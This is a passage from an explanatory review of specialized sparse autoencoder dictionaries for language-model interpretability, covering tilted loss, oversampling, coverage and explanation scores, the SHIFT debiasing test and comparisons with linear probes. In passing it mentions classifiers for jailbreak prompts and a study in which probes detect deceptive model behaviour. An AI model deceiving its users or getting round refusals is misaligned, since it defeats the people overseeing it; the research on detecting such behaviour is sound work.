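Claude 3.5 Sonnet then wrote explanations of the latents and rated how varied the texts that activated each one were. The tilted dictionary had more latents at both ends of the scale. One responded to children's stories in general, covering characters, emotions and dialogue. Another fired only on "an" where it introduced something new. The researchers regard the narrow latents as specialists in rare patterns, but "an" is a common word even in children's stories.

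The experiment is too small to show whether a tilted dictionary gains latents for rare concepts. With 64 latents, a quarter of them active on every token, a dictionary has to blend many concepts into each latent. The tilted loss distributed error more evenly across these blended latents. A dictionary with thousands of latents might respond differently, because it could give a rare concept its own latent.

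Muhamed and colleagues also offer a proof that the tilted loss leads to latents that are easier to interpret, on the principle that the better explanation is the one that takes fewer bits to write down. They consider a common group of 900 data points and a rare group of 100. Recording whether a latent fires takes H(p) bits per data point if it fires with probability p:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

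In the paper's numerical example, the tilted loss raises the firing probability on the common group from 0.10 to 0.12 and lowers it on the rare group from 0.5 to 0.1, for a calculated saving of 25.2 bits per latent. But the calculation uses 0.031 bits for the difference between H(0.12) and H(0.10), which is actually 0.060. With the correct value, the common group takes 54.3 more bits and the rare group 53.1 fewer, so the tilted dictionary's description is slightly longer. The proof also assumes these changes in firing probability instead of deriving them from the loss, so it shows only that the tilted loss could shorten the description under favorable conditions.

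### Fine-tuning on physics text with a tilt

Training a large dictionary from scratch takes a lot of compute, so Muhamed and colleagues next used the tilted loss for fine-tuning. They repeated their physics experiment on the text that dense retrieval selected, using the same training settings, once with a tilt of 500 and once with 10⁹. They plotted the language model's perplexity against L0, as they had for the retrieval methods.

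At an L0 between 85 and 100, the tilted dictionaries did about as well as the one fine-tuned on the same text with the ordinary loss, but outside this range their reconstruction errors were higher. For the dictionaries trained on toxic text at a tilt of 500, the usable range was 100 to 140. The researchers had compared their retrieval methods on physics at an L0 of 60 to 140, so the tilted loss was competitive in only a small part of that range. Both usable ranges are well above the L0 at which the cleanest first-letter latents appeared in the early and middle layers of Gemma 2 2B, though that is a different model.

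At very high or low L0, training with Adam, the standard optimization method for neural networks, gave a higher average loss or left many latents inactive. Li and colleagues show that the maximum curvature of the tilted loss grows in proportion to t when t is large, so a step size that works for the average loss can overshoot. Their proof assumes simpler models than a dictionary, but dictionaries probably have the same difficulty. During training, Muhamed and colleagues raised the sparsity penalty λ when L0 was above the target range and lowered it when L0 was below. This kept L0 under control over a wider range and prevented inactive latents at low L0, although they do not publish curves for these runs.

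The exponentials can also overflow. At a tilt of 500, a loss of 5 gives exp(2500), which is too large to store even in double precision. Subtracting the batch's largest loss from every loss before taking exponentials prevents this and leaves the weights unchanged. Li and colleagues report that tilted training took two to three times as long as ordinary training in their case studies, none of which involved dictionaries. The overhead should be smaller for a dictionary, where most of the compute goes into producing the activations, unless the tilted loss needs many more steps.

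On the physics test set, many latents in the tilted dictionaries fired less often than those in the baseline trained on unselected web text, especially at the higher tilt, while some others became broader. Muhamed and colleagues interpret the drop as specialization in rare concepts, but a latent could also fire less because training made it less useful. Among the first ten latents, four were active on the test set in the dictionary with a tilt of 500, compared with seven after ordinary fine-tuning and six in the original dictionary.

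The tilted loss at best tied on patched loss, so that metric gives no reason to prefer it. The case for the tilted loss depends on how many rare tokens its latents cover and how easy those latents are to explain, which the next section examines.

### High loss is not the same as rarity

The tilted loss gives more weight to tokens with large errors, but a missing rare concept is only one cause of a large error. Reconstruction error is a squared distance, so a token whose activation is twice as long has four times the error if the dictionary misses the same share of it. Garbled text, unusual formatting and tokens with very large activations could all receive high weights. Farthest-point sampling has a similar weakness. Dividing each token's error by the squared length of its activation would remove the effect of activation size, but would not help with garbled text.

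A missing rare concept may also add too little to the loss to stand out. Suppose, for illustration, that the losses of ordinary tokens follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and that a missing Meissner latent adds 1 to a token's loss. With a tilt of 1, that token's average weight rises by a factor of e, or about 2.7. With an extreme tilt, only the token with the highest loss in each batch counts. In a batch of 4,096 tokens, that would be the Meissner token about 0.6% of the time, compared with 0.02% for an ordinary token. Its average weight would rise by a factor of about 24, well short of the hundredfold increase from a 10% share of physics text. In the other 99.4% of batches, an unrelated token would get all the weight.

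The tilted loss only reweights the tokens already in a batch, so it cannot give the dictionary more examples of a rare concept. At one occurrence per ten million tokens, the Meissner concept appears in about one in 2,400 batches of 4,096 tokens, and a thousand training steps on general text would probably not include it at all. Even if a Meissner token always had the largest loss, tilting could raise the concept's total weight by at most a factor of 4,096.

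Very large tilts waste most of the training text. With a tilt of 500, a token whose loss is 0.01 higher than another's gets about 150 times the weight. With a tilt of 10⁹, each batch effectively contributes a single token. If Muhamed and colleagues applied the tilt to individual tokens in their physics runs, about 1,000 of the 4.1 million tokens they processed would have determined nearly all of the training. A moderate tilt that spreads the weight over a few hundred tokens per batch would be less vulnerable to a single strange example, but Muhamed and colleagues did not test tilts between 0 and 500.

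Li and colleagues extend their method to tilts at two levels, which offers a way to separate rare subjects from noise. To apply this to dictionaries, a researcher would sort the training text into groups, such as subjects or retrieved clusters of pages. Within each group, they would use the ordinary average or a negative tilt, so that a few strange tokens have little influence. A positive tilt across groups would then give more weight to the groups that the dictionary reconstructs worst overall. The published dictionary experiments use only one level.

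### Choosing between them

Oversampling requires the researcher to name the topic in advance and find text about it, but it lets them calculate how much more frequent a concept will become and choose the share of that text accordingly. The tilted loss needs no list of topics, so it could in principle help with gaps that nobody has thought to look for, but the researcher cannot direct it towards a particular concept. According to Muhamed and colleagues, tilted dictionaries cover more concepts, while ordinary ones allow finer control over single concepts. They used ordinary dictionaries to remove gender information from a classifier of biographies.

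For a known concept such as the Meissner effect, oversampling is therefore the better choice within a single training run. It is less clear how oversampling compares with freezing a dictionary and adding latents, because Anthropic did not measure general coverage. In the closest available test, Koriagin and colleagues fine-tuned an existing dictionary on mixtures of diplomatic and general text, and every mixture did worse than the residual dictionary. Mixing the text from the start of training may work better.

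The two methods can be combined, as when Muhamed and colleagues applied a tilt to retrieved physics text. On a mixture of domain and general text, the tilt raises the effective share of the domain text if the dictionary reconstructs that text worse. For example, if physics text makes up 10% of the mixture, the tilt is 1, and physics losses average 0.5 higher with a similar spread, the physics tokens would carry about 15% of the weight. Researchers would have to account for this increase, or general concepts would lose more latents than planned.

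## Testing whether the new latents are new, readable and useful

The researcher can now train a fine-tuned dictionary and a residual one on physics text, as well as others that use oversampling or the tilted loss. The researcher can rank them by explained variance, but the top-ranked one may still lack a latent for the Meissner effect. According to *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, better reconstruction may also be a poor guide to performance on practical tasks. Researchers have therefore tested the latents themselves, though each of their tests can give a good score for the wrong reason.

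### Conditions for a fair comparison

Two dictionaries are comparable only if they have the same number of latents and the same L0 on the test text, because having more latents or more active latents improves reconstruction whatever the training text. For a residual dictionary, both counts include the latents of the frozen general dictionary. Because L0 changes with the text, the researcher should train each dictionary at several sparsity levels, measure L0 on the physics test set and compare the resulting curves.

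The test text should come from a different source than the training text, for example lecture notes if the dictionary was trained on papers. Otherwise a dictionary can score better by learning the layout of its training source. The researcher should also search the retrieved text for copies of the test documents, since a corpus collected from the web may contain them.

A new dictionary must also outperform a general one given the same amount of extra training. Fine-tuning the general dictionary on more general text shows how much of the gain comes from the extra training alone. Fine-tuning it on the domain text is the simplest alternative to adding latents. The table compares the main experiments against these conditions.

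| Experiment | Same width | Same L0 | Test text from another source | Fine-tuned general dictionary as baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muhamed and colleagues, physics | Yes | Yes | Yes | On general text |
| Drori, textbooks | Nearly, for fine-tuned and residual | Yes | No | On domain text |
| Koriagin and colleagues, three domains | Yes, for methods that add latents | No, up to 9 latents per token apart | No | On domain text and on mixtures |
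| *Resurrecting the Salmon*, medicine | Yes | Yes | No | None |

The physics experiment comes closest to meeting all the conditions, but it compares fine-tuned dictionaries only with one another, so it does not show whether a residual dictionary would have done better.

### Rare words among a latent's top ten

A language model ends its computation by multiplying its last activation by a matrix U, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The results are called logits, and the token with the highest logit is the model's most likely next token. The logit lens applies the same matrix directly to a latent's decoder direction d:

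score of token t = U_t · d

The highest-scoring tokens are the ones that the latent makes the model more likely to predict.

Muhamed and colleagues used this to check whether their physics dictionary covers rare words. They grouped the tokens in the arXiv physics test set by frequency and calculated for each group

Coverage = (tokens that are in the top ten of at least one latent) / (all tokens in the group).

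The researchers compared two fine-tuned dictionaries at an L0 of 100, one trained on unselected web text and one on text found by dense retrieval. The one trained on retrieved text covered a clearly larger share of the rare tokens, and many of the tokens it covered were specific to physics. A test on toxic text gave a similar result. The researchers published both results as plots, without percentages.

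Part of any coverage score is due to chance. With 16,384 latents and ten places each, the dictionary has 163,840 places for a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens. If every latent's top ten were a random draw, the dictionary would still cover

1 − exp(−163,840 / 256,000) = 47%

of the tokens in every group, including the rarest. Real latents do not draw tokens at random, but a dictionary with random decoder directions would make a useful control, and the published test does not include one.

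A rare token is also an imperfect proxy for a rare concept. The model may split "Meissner" into several pieces that also occur in other names, and a passage can describe the expulsion of a magnetic field using only common words. Some of the rarest tokens in physics papers are probably fragments of formulas or surnames. The logit lens also skips the layers after layer 12, and those layers can change how a direction affects the prediction.

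The test's most serious weakness is that it uses only the decoder. A small change in a latent's decoder direction d can put a new token in its top ten without changing when the latent fires. If the rows of U have equal length and point in random directions relative to d, then in 2,048 dimensions the tenth-best of 256,000 tokens would have a cosine of about 0.087 with d. Turning d by five degrees towards a rare token gives that token the same cosine, while the new direction still has a cosine of 0.996 with the old one. Real latents that promote particular words have higher scores in their top ten, so their directions would have to turn further to admit a new token.

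This matters because Drori found that fine-tuning barely changes the encoder, so the latents keep their old interpretations. A fine-tuned dictionary should then gain few new concepts, yet the physics dictionary covers more rare tokens. These findings could both hold if fine-tuning turned many decoder directions slightly towards physics words while the latents kept firing on the same text. The magnetism latent from the earlier example would then have "Meissner" among its top tokens but still fire on every mention of magnetism.

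Nobody appears to have tested this hypothesis, and there are reasons to doubt it. The two experiments used different text and different dictionary designs, and more latents in the physics dictionary gained activations than lost them. A direct test would find the latents that have each rare token in their top ten, then check whether they fire just before that token appears, where the model has to predict it. If they fire there no more often after fine-tuning than before, the gain in coverage is only a change in the decoder.

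The tilted loss appeared to improve coverage further. Muhamed and colleagues plotted how the covered tokens are distributed from common to rare. The tail held a larger share of them with a tilt of 500 than with ordinary fine-tuning, and a larger share still with a tilt of 10⁹, though on toxic text the curves for the two tilts overlapped. However, they scaled each curve to a total of 1, so the plots don't show how many tokens were covered. The following numbers are invented.

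| | Common tokens covered | Rare tokens covered | Rare share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary A | 6,000 | 2,000 | 25% |
| Dictionary B | 3,000 | 1,500 | 33% |

Dictionary B would look better on the scaled plot even though it covers fewer rare tokens. The plots therefore support the claim that a tilt shifts the balance towards the tail, but they don't show whether it increases the number of rare tokens covered.

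### Similarity to the old latents

Another way to look for new concepts is to find each new latent's nearest old latents, by the cosine of their directions, and compare what they respond to. Koriagin and colleagues did this for five latents from their residual dictionary for chemistry. For the latent for oxygen in chemical contexts, the nearest latents in the general dictionary were for numerical thresholds, names of people and phrases about risk. For a latent about chemical and thermal stability, they were for durability, legal protection and responsibility for safety. The latent for energy values in chemistry had more closely related neighbours, including one for terms describing chemical reactions.

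The researchers selected the five examples, so these examples provide little evidence about the other 1,019 latents. Residual latents have low cosines with the old ones partly because of their training target, so the general dictionary could already have an oxygen latent that points in quite a different direction from the new one. Searching that dictionary with labelled passages about oxygen would find such a latent if it exists.

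Koriagin and colleagues also drew a two-dimensional map of the latents from all their residual dictionaries. Latents from the same domain cluster together, Russian lies next to Polish, and Italian next to Portuguese. This shows that the dictionaries learned something specific to each language. But the map would look much the same if many latents in a dictionary shared one direction that marks the language, so it is weak evidence that the dictionaries learned thousands of separate concepts.

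### Explanation scores

A latent is only useful to a reader if its behaviour fits a description. The detection score, already used for the medical dictionaries, measures how well a language model can use an explanation of the latent to predict which new passages make it fire. The fuzzing score measures how well the model can use the explanation to tell whether the words marked in a passage are the ones on which the latent fired. An explanation that names only the general subject can score well on detection, but fuzzing also requires it to identify the right words.

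Muhamed and colleagues used a form of detection for their physics dictionaries. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote each explanation from the ten passages that activated the latent most strongly, then judged whether the latent fired on ten new passages, five of which activated it. The score was the F1 of its answers. Ordinary fine-tuning on physics text did not beat the unselected baseline, but the dictionaries trained with a tilt scored higher than both.

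With five passages of each kind, a model that always answered "yes" would have a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67. Scores near 0.67 therefore can't be used to judge an explanation, and the useful range is much narrower than 0 to 1. Writing the explanation from only the passages that activate the latent most strongly also leaves out its weaker activations, which can make up most of its activity, as the dispute over the Golden Gate Bridge latent showed.

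The researchers attribute the higher scores to coarser latents, which combine several patterns and are easier to describe. They cite earlier work in which scores fell as dictionaries grew wider and their latents finer. A test that favors coarse latents could lead a researcher who wants a fine one, such as a latent for the Meissner effect, to choose the wrong dictionary. For example, the published explanations for the dictionary with a tilt of 500 describe the digit 0 in scientific notation, mathematical symbols, punctuation between terms and commas after clauses. All four are easy to read, but none concerns a physical concept. The scores in the medical comparison had the same weakness.

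Koriagin and colleagues scored all 1,024 latents of their chemistry dictionary and a random sample of 1,024 latents from the general one.

| | Detection, mean (median) | Fuzzing, mean (median) |
|---|---|---|
| General dictionary, on general web text | 0.67 (0.65) | 0.64 (0.60) |
| Residual dictionary, on chemistry text | 0.75 (0.77) | 0.68 (0.68) |

Detection scores have a standard deviation of about 0.16 within each group. With a thousand latents in each group, a difference of 0.08 is about eleven times its standard error, so sampling error does not explain it. The difference is still modest, because if the scores follow a normal distribution, a random chemistry latent will score higher than a random general latent about 63% of the time.

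Because the two groups were scored on different text, the gap could come from the text instead of the latents. The chemistry text may make it easier to predict where a latent fires because its style is uniform, or harder because passages that do not activate a chemistry latent are still about chemistry. Scoring the general dictionary's latents on the chemistry text would settle the question. Koriagin and colleagues also do not define their scores. If detection is an F1 score on balanced passages, a model that always answers "yes" would match the general dictionary's 0.67. If it is an accuracy, guessing would give 0.5.

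Averaging over latents introduces a further distortion. Smith and colleagues recommend also weighting each latent's score by how often it fires:

Weighted score = Σ fⱼ sⱼ / Σ fⱼ,

where sⱼ is the score of latent j and fⱼ is the share of tokens on which it fires. Suppose a residual dictionary has 1,000 latents that score 0.9 and each fire on one token in 10,000, and 24 latents that score 0.5 and each fire on one token in five. The plain average is 0.89. The weighted average is 0.51, because the 24 unclear latents account for 98% of all firing. A reader who looks at the active latents on a random sentence would nearly always see the unclear ones.

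For rare concepts, the weighted average has the opposite weakness, because the latents of interest barely affect it. Reporting scores separately for different firing rates is better. This would also make dictionaries easier to compare, since Smith and colleagues found that latents that fire more often tend to score lower at every sparsity level they tested. A specialized dictionary could therefore score higher just because its latents fire less often.

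Drori's blind ratings measured whether a latent concerns the subject, which detection and fuzzing do not. This makes the ratings a useful complement to both methods, despite the small number of raters.

### Removing gender from a classifier of biographies

A specialized dictionary can also be judged by whether it improves performance on a practical task. Muhamed and colleagues chose the task of telling professors from nurses in Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies. In the training set, all the professors are men and all the nurses are women, so a classifier can use gender instead of profession. The test set has equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. The most informative measure is worst-group accuracy, the lowest of the classifier's accuracies on these four groups.

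The classifier is a linear probe that reads the average activation over a biography at the second-to-last layer of Pythia-70M. The researchers edited it with a method called SHIFT, which works in four steps:

1. Find the latents that most affect the classifier's output.
2. Decide which of them have nothing to do with the task.
3. Switch those latents off.
4. Optionally, retrain the probe on the same biased data.

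In the original method, a person makes the decision in step 2. Muhamed and colleagues automated it by ranking latents by their effect on predicting gender in the balanced set, then removing between 1 and 200 of them. They chose the number that gave the best profession accuracy on development data. This requires labels that SHIFT is meant to work without, so the results show how well the latents can perform with good selection. A person choosing latents by reading explanations might do worse.

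The general dictionaries had 32,768 latents each and covered three places in every layer of the model. They were trained on two billion tokens from the Pile, a broad public corpus. To specialize them, the researchers used dense retrieval with five biographies as the seed set to collect 8 million tokens from the Pile, then fine-tuned all the dictionaries on this text once.

The table gives the results in percent. Gender accuracy measures how well the classifier's answers match gender, so 50 is ideal.

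| Method | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased classifier, unedited | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| Similarity to 20 profession keywords | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 |
| Single neurons switched off | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| General dictionary | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| Specialized dictionary | 90.2 | 53.4 | 88.5 |
| General dictionary, probe retrained | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
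| Specialized dictionary, probe retrained | 93.4 | 51.9 | 89.5 |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

Without retraining the linear probe, the specialized dictionary raises worst-group accuracy by 12.5 percentage points, the figure Muhamed and colleagues give in their abstract. After retraining, the difference is 0.5 points, which could easily be noise, and they report no spread over repeated runs. There is little reason to skip retraining, because it takes little compute and uses only the biased data a researcher already has.

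In a second experiment, Muhamed and colleagues created large gaps in each general dictionary by keeping only its first 4,096 latents, one eighth of its width. They then fine-tuned these smaller dictionaries on the same retrieved text.

| Dictionary cut to one eighth | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 80.5 | 68.2 | 48.6 |
| Specialized | 89.6 | 52.2 | 78.8 |
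| General, probe retrained | 80.0 | 68.8 | 57.1 |
| Specialized, probe retrained | 93.2 | 52.1 | 88.5 |

Here an advantage of 31 points remains after retraining. This shows that 8 million well-chosen tokens can restore much of what a dictionary lacks. But a wide dictionary with seven eighths of its latents removed is damaged, and one trained at a width of 4,096 from the start would have used its latents better. The researchers also did not fine-tune the cut dictionaries on general text. Gendered words are common everywhere, so 8 million tokens of ordinary web text might have repaired much of the damage too.

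There is a deeper problem with using this task to judge specialized dictionaries. Muhamed and colleagues report that, among the latents that affect the classifier, they found many more for gendered pronouns, gendered names, nursing and academia with the specialized dictionary. But pronouns are among the most frequent words in English. Representing them better may make a dictionary better, but this result is not evidence about rare concepts.

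The task is also easier than it looks, because much of it can be done by removing single-token features. The online post *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* re-examined the original SHIFT experiment, where switching off 55 hand-picked latents gave a profession accuracy of 88.5% and a worst-group accuracy of 76%. Ten of those latents belong to the dictionary for the embedding layer, where the model has not yet combined any words, so they can respond only to single tokens. Switching off only these ten gave 85.6% profession accuracy and 72.3% worst-group accuracy, compared with 84% and 58.5% for switching off the other 45.

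The post then tested a method that uses no dictionary. Deleting pronouns and gendered titles from the biased training data and training a probe on layer 1 gave 93.7% on profession and 89.2% on the worst group, about as good as the specialized dictionary with a retrained probe. At layer 4, which the original experiment used, the same deletion gave only 86.5% on profession. On a different language model, a probe on the embeddings alone reached 92.7%. The post concludes that Bias in Bios is a poor test bed for SHIFT, but does not argue that SHIFT itself is a bad method.

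The original experiment's 88.5% and 76% are also identical to the figures that Muhamed and colleagues give for their general dictionary, even though they describe selecting latents automatically and the original experiment selected them by hand. This may be a coincidence. If they took the row from the earlier study, the 12.5-point gap compares latents picked by hand with latents picked automatically using balanced labels, and part of the gap would come from the difference in selection method.

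### Dictionaries against linear probes

When a researcher has labelled passages, the natural baseline for a latent is a linear probe, and no single latent can outperform the best linear probe at the same layer. Researchers had still hoped that latents would do better on unfamiliar inputs, because a classifier that relies on a few clear concepts should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns.

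Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this by classifying prompts as harmful or harmless with activations from layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They trained on 4,046 prompts and tested on 3,850 others from different sources, including new jailbreaks (prompts worded to get around a model's refusals) and harmless prompts that look harmful. A linear probe on the activations was almost perfect, with a ROC AUC of 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. No single latent could fit the training set. A classifier on about 20 latents fitted it and did well on similar prompts, but was distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones.

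The team suspected that the public Gemma Scope dictionaries lacked concepts specific to conversations, so it also tested versions fine-tuned on the model's own chat responses. Fine-tuning closed about half the gap to the linear probe. Training new dictionaries only on chat data gave about the same result, as did mixing the harmful and harmless prompts into the fine-tuning text.

Fine-tuning may find so few new latents because every latent is already taken and cannot easily switch to a new concept. To test this, Smith and colleagues reset a random share of the latents before fine-tuning. If taken latents were the main obstacle, resetting should have helped, but it made no significant difference to the classifiers and lowered the explanation scores. The team warns that its measurements may be too noisy to reveal small effects. The reset latents also had only a short fine-tuning run to develop.

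Smith and colleagues then trained probes on the dictionary's reconstruction instead of the activation. On the unfamiliar prompts, the score fell by 0.048 with the original dictionary and by 0.039 with the fine-tuned one. Fine-tuning therefore recovered only about a fifth of the relevant information lost in reconstruction.

The linear probe scored 0.999, so dictionaries could only match it or do worse on this test. Smith and colleagues had also used latents to clean the data. A latent that responded to question marks was among the best at separating the two classes, because only the harmless prompts contained questions. Removing such differences also helped the linear probe, so the comparison slightly favors the probe.

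Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether latents add anything to existing methods, which is more lenient than requiring latents to beat them. They found that adding dictionary-based classifiers to baselines did not consistently beat combining baselines alone. They also found that simple methods identify accidental patterns in a dataset about as well as dictionaries do. Apollo Research, a safety organization, found that linear probes beat dictionary-based ones at detecting deceptive behaviour. A specialized dictionary that does well on such tests should also have to beat one with a random, frozen encoder or decoder, because the ones Korznikov and colleagues trained in 2026 performed nearly as well as fully trained dictionaries.

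Sam Marks, who helped develop SHIFT, argues that poor probing results are not evidence that the latents fail to represent concepts, because even a perfect dictionary might not yield classifiers that generalize better. He thinks the experiments test a general claim about classification, that classifiers generalize better when they depend on few concepts. A member of the Google DeepMind team replied that a result slightly below the probe's would have been acceptable, but that a large gap suggests the dictionary failed to find the right concept.

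The two sides agree more about where dictionaries might help. A dictionary offers candidate concepts without anyone first naming them or labelling examples, as training a probe requires. A commenter on *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* argues that the probing results matter little to someone who only wants to discover unknown concepts, but still finds them disappointing. Marks puts more weight on using dictionaries to remove an unwanted concept when no labelled data can isolate it. He accepts that deleting gendered words works on Bias in Bios and says this weakens his confidence that SHIFT will work on harder tasks. But deletion works only when the unwanted concept corresponds to a list of words. It would not separate what a model believes from what it expects a person to believe. Another participant doubts that such cases will arise often, since researchers could put the same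 effort into collecting better data.

Muhamed and colleagues propose a third use for the latents, as an alarm. A researcher would tag the latents that respond to rare, worrying concepts, then examine any input that strongly activates one of them. They expect the tilted loss to suit this use because, in their children's-story experiment, it produced stronger activations concentrated in fewer latents. They did not test the alarm, and a probe would be the obvious alternative for any concept that someone has thought to tag.

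The most relevant test of a specialized dictionary would be whether it helps people discover concepts. A researcher could take the glossary of a physics textbook, give each candidate dictionary to readers who have not seen the glossary, and count how many glossary terms they find by browsing the latents for a fixed time. The researcher would use probes only to confirm that the language model represents each term. A second group of readers could search the same text with a language model or a clustering method, which take less compute than a dictionary. None of the experiments on specialized dictionaries described so far includes such a comparison.

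### Different seeds, different latents

All these tests evaluate one trained dictionary, but training starts from random weights. Ghosh and colleagues note that dictionaries trained on the same data from different random seeds learn substantially different latents. A latent for the Meissner effect may therefore appear in one run but not in another, even if both dictionaries reconstruct physics text equally well.

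Comparing methods on a single run each is unreliable. If two methods each have a 50% chance of producing the latent, there is a 25% chance that the first succeeds and the second fails, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that the first is better. Even if a method succeeds in all five of five runs, the researcher can conclude with 95% confidence only that its true success rate is above 55%. Testing many concepts at once helps, for example by comparing how many of 200 glossary terms gain a latent in each run.

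The published experiments give little information on whether the same latents appear in different training runs. Muhamed and colleagues averaged their reconstruction curves over three runs but did not report whether the latents matched. Their runs also started from the same general dictionary, so most latents would match because fine-tuning changes them so little. Residual dictionaries start from random weights, so their latents should vary more. A latent that recurs across seeds is less likely to be an accident of one run, though a real concept may gain a latent in only some runs.

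The following results are invented. They show how the tests could disagree for the Meissner effect, using three seeds for each new dictionary.

| Dictionary | Explained variance on physics text | Meissner token in a latent's top ten | F1 of the best latent, by seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 0.66 | No | 0.38 |
| Fine-tuned on physics text | 0.72 | Yes | 0.38, 0.40, 0.39 |
| Residual | 0.71 | Yes | 0.81, 0.42, 0.78 |

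The fine-tuned dictionary has the best reconstruction and passes the logit-lens test, but its best latent detects the effect no better than before fine-tuning. The residual dictionary gains a usable latent in two runs out of three, so a researcher who had trained only the second seed would have concluded that the method does not work. A researcher who keeps the first seed because of its score should measure it again on new passages, since the best of three scores on the same test set is partly due to luck.
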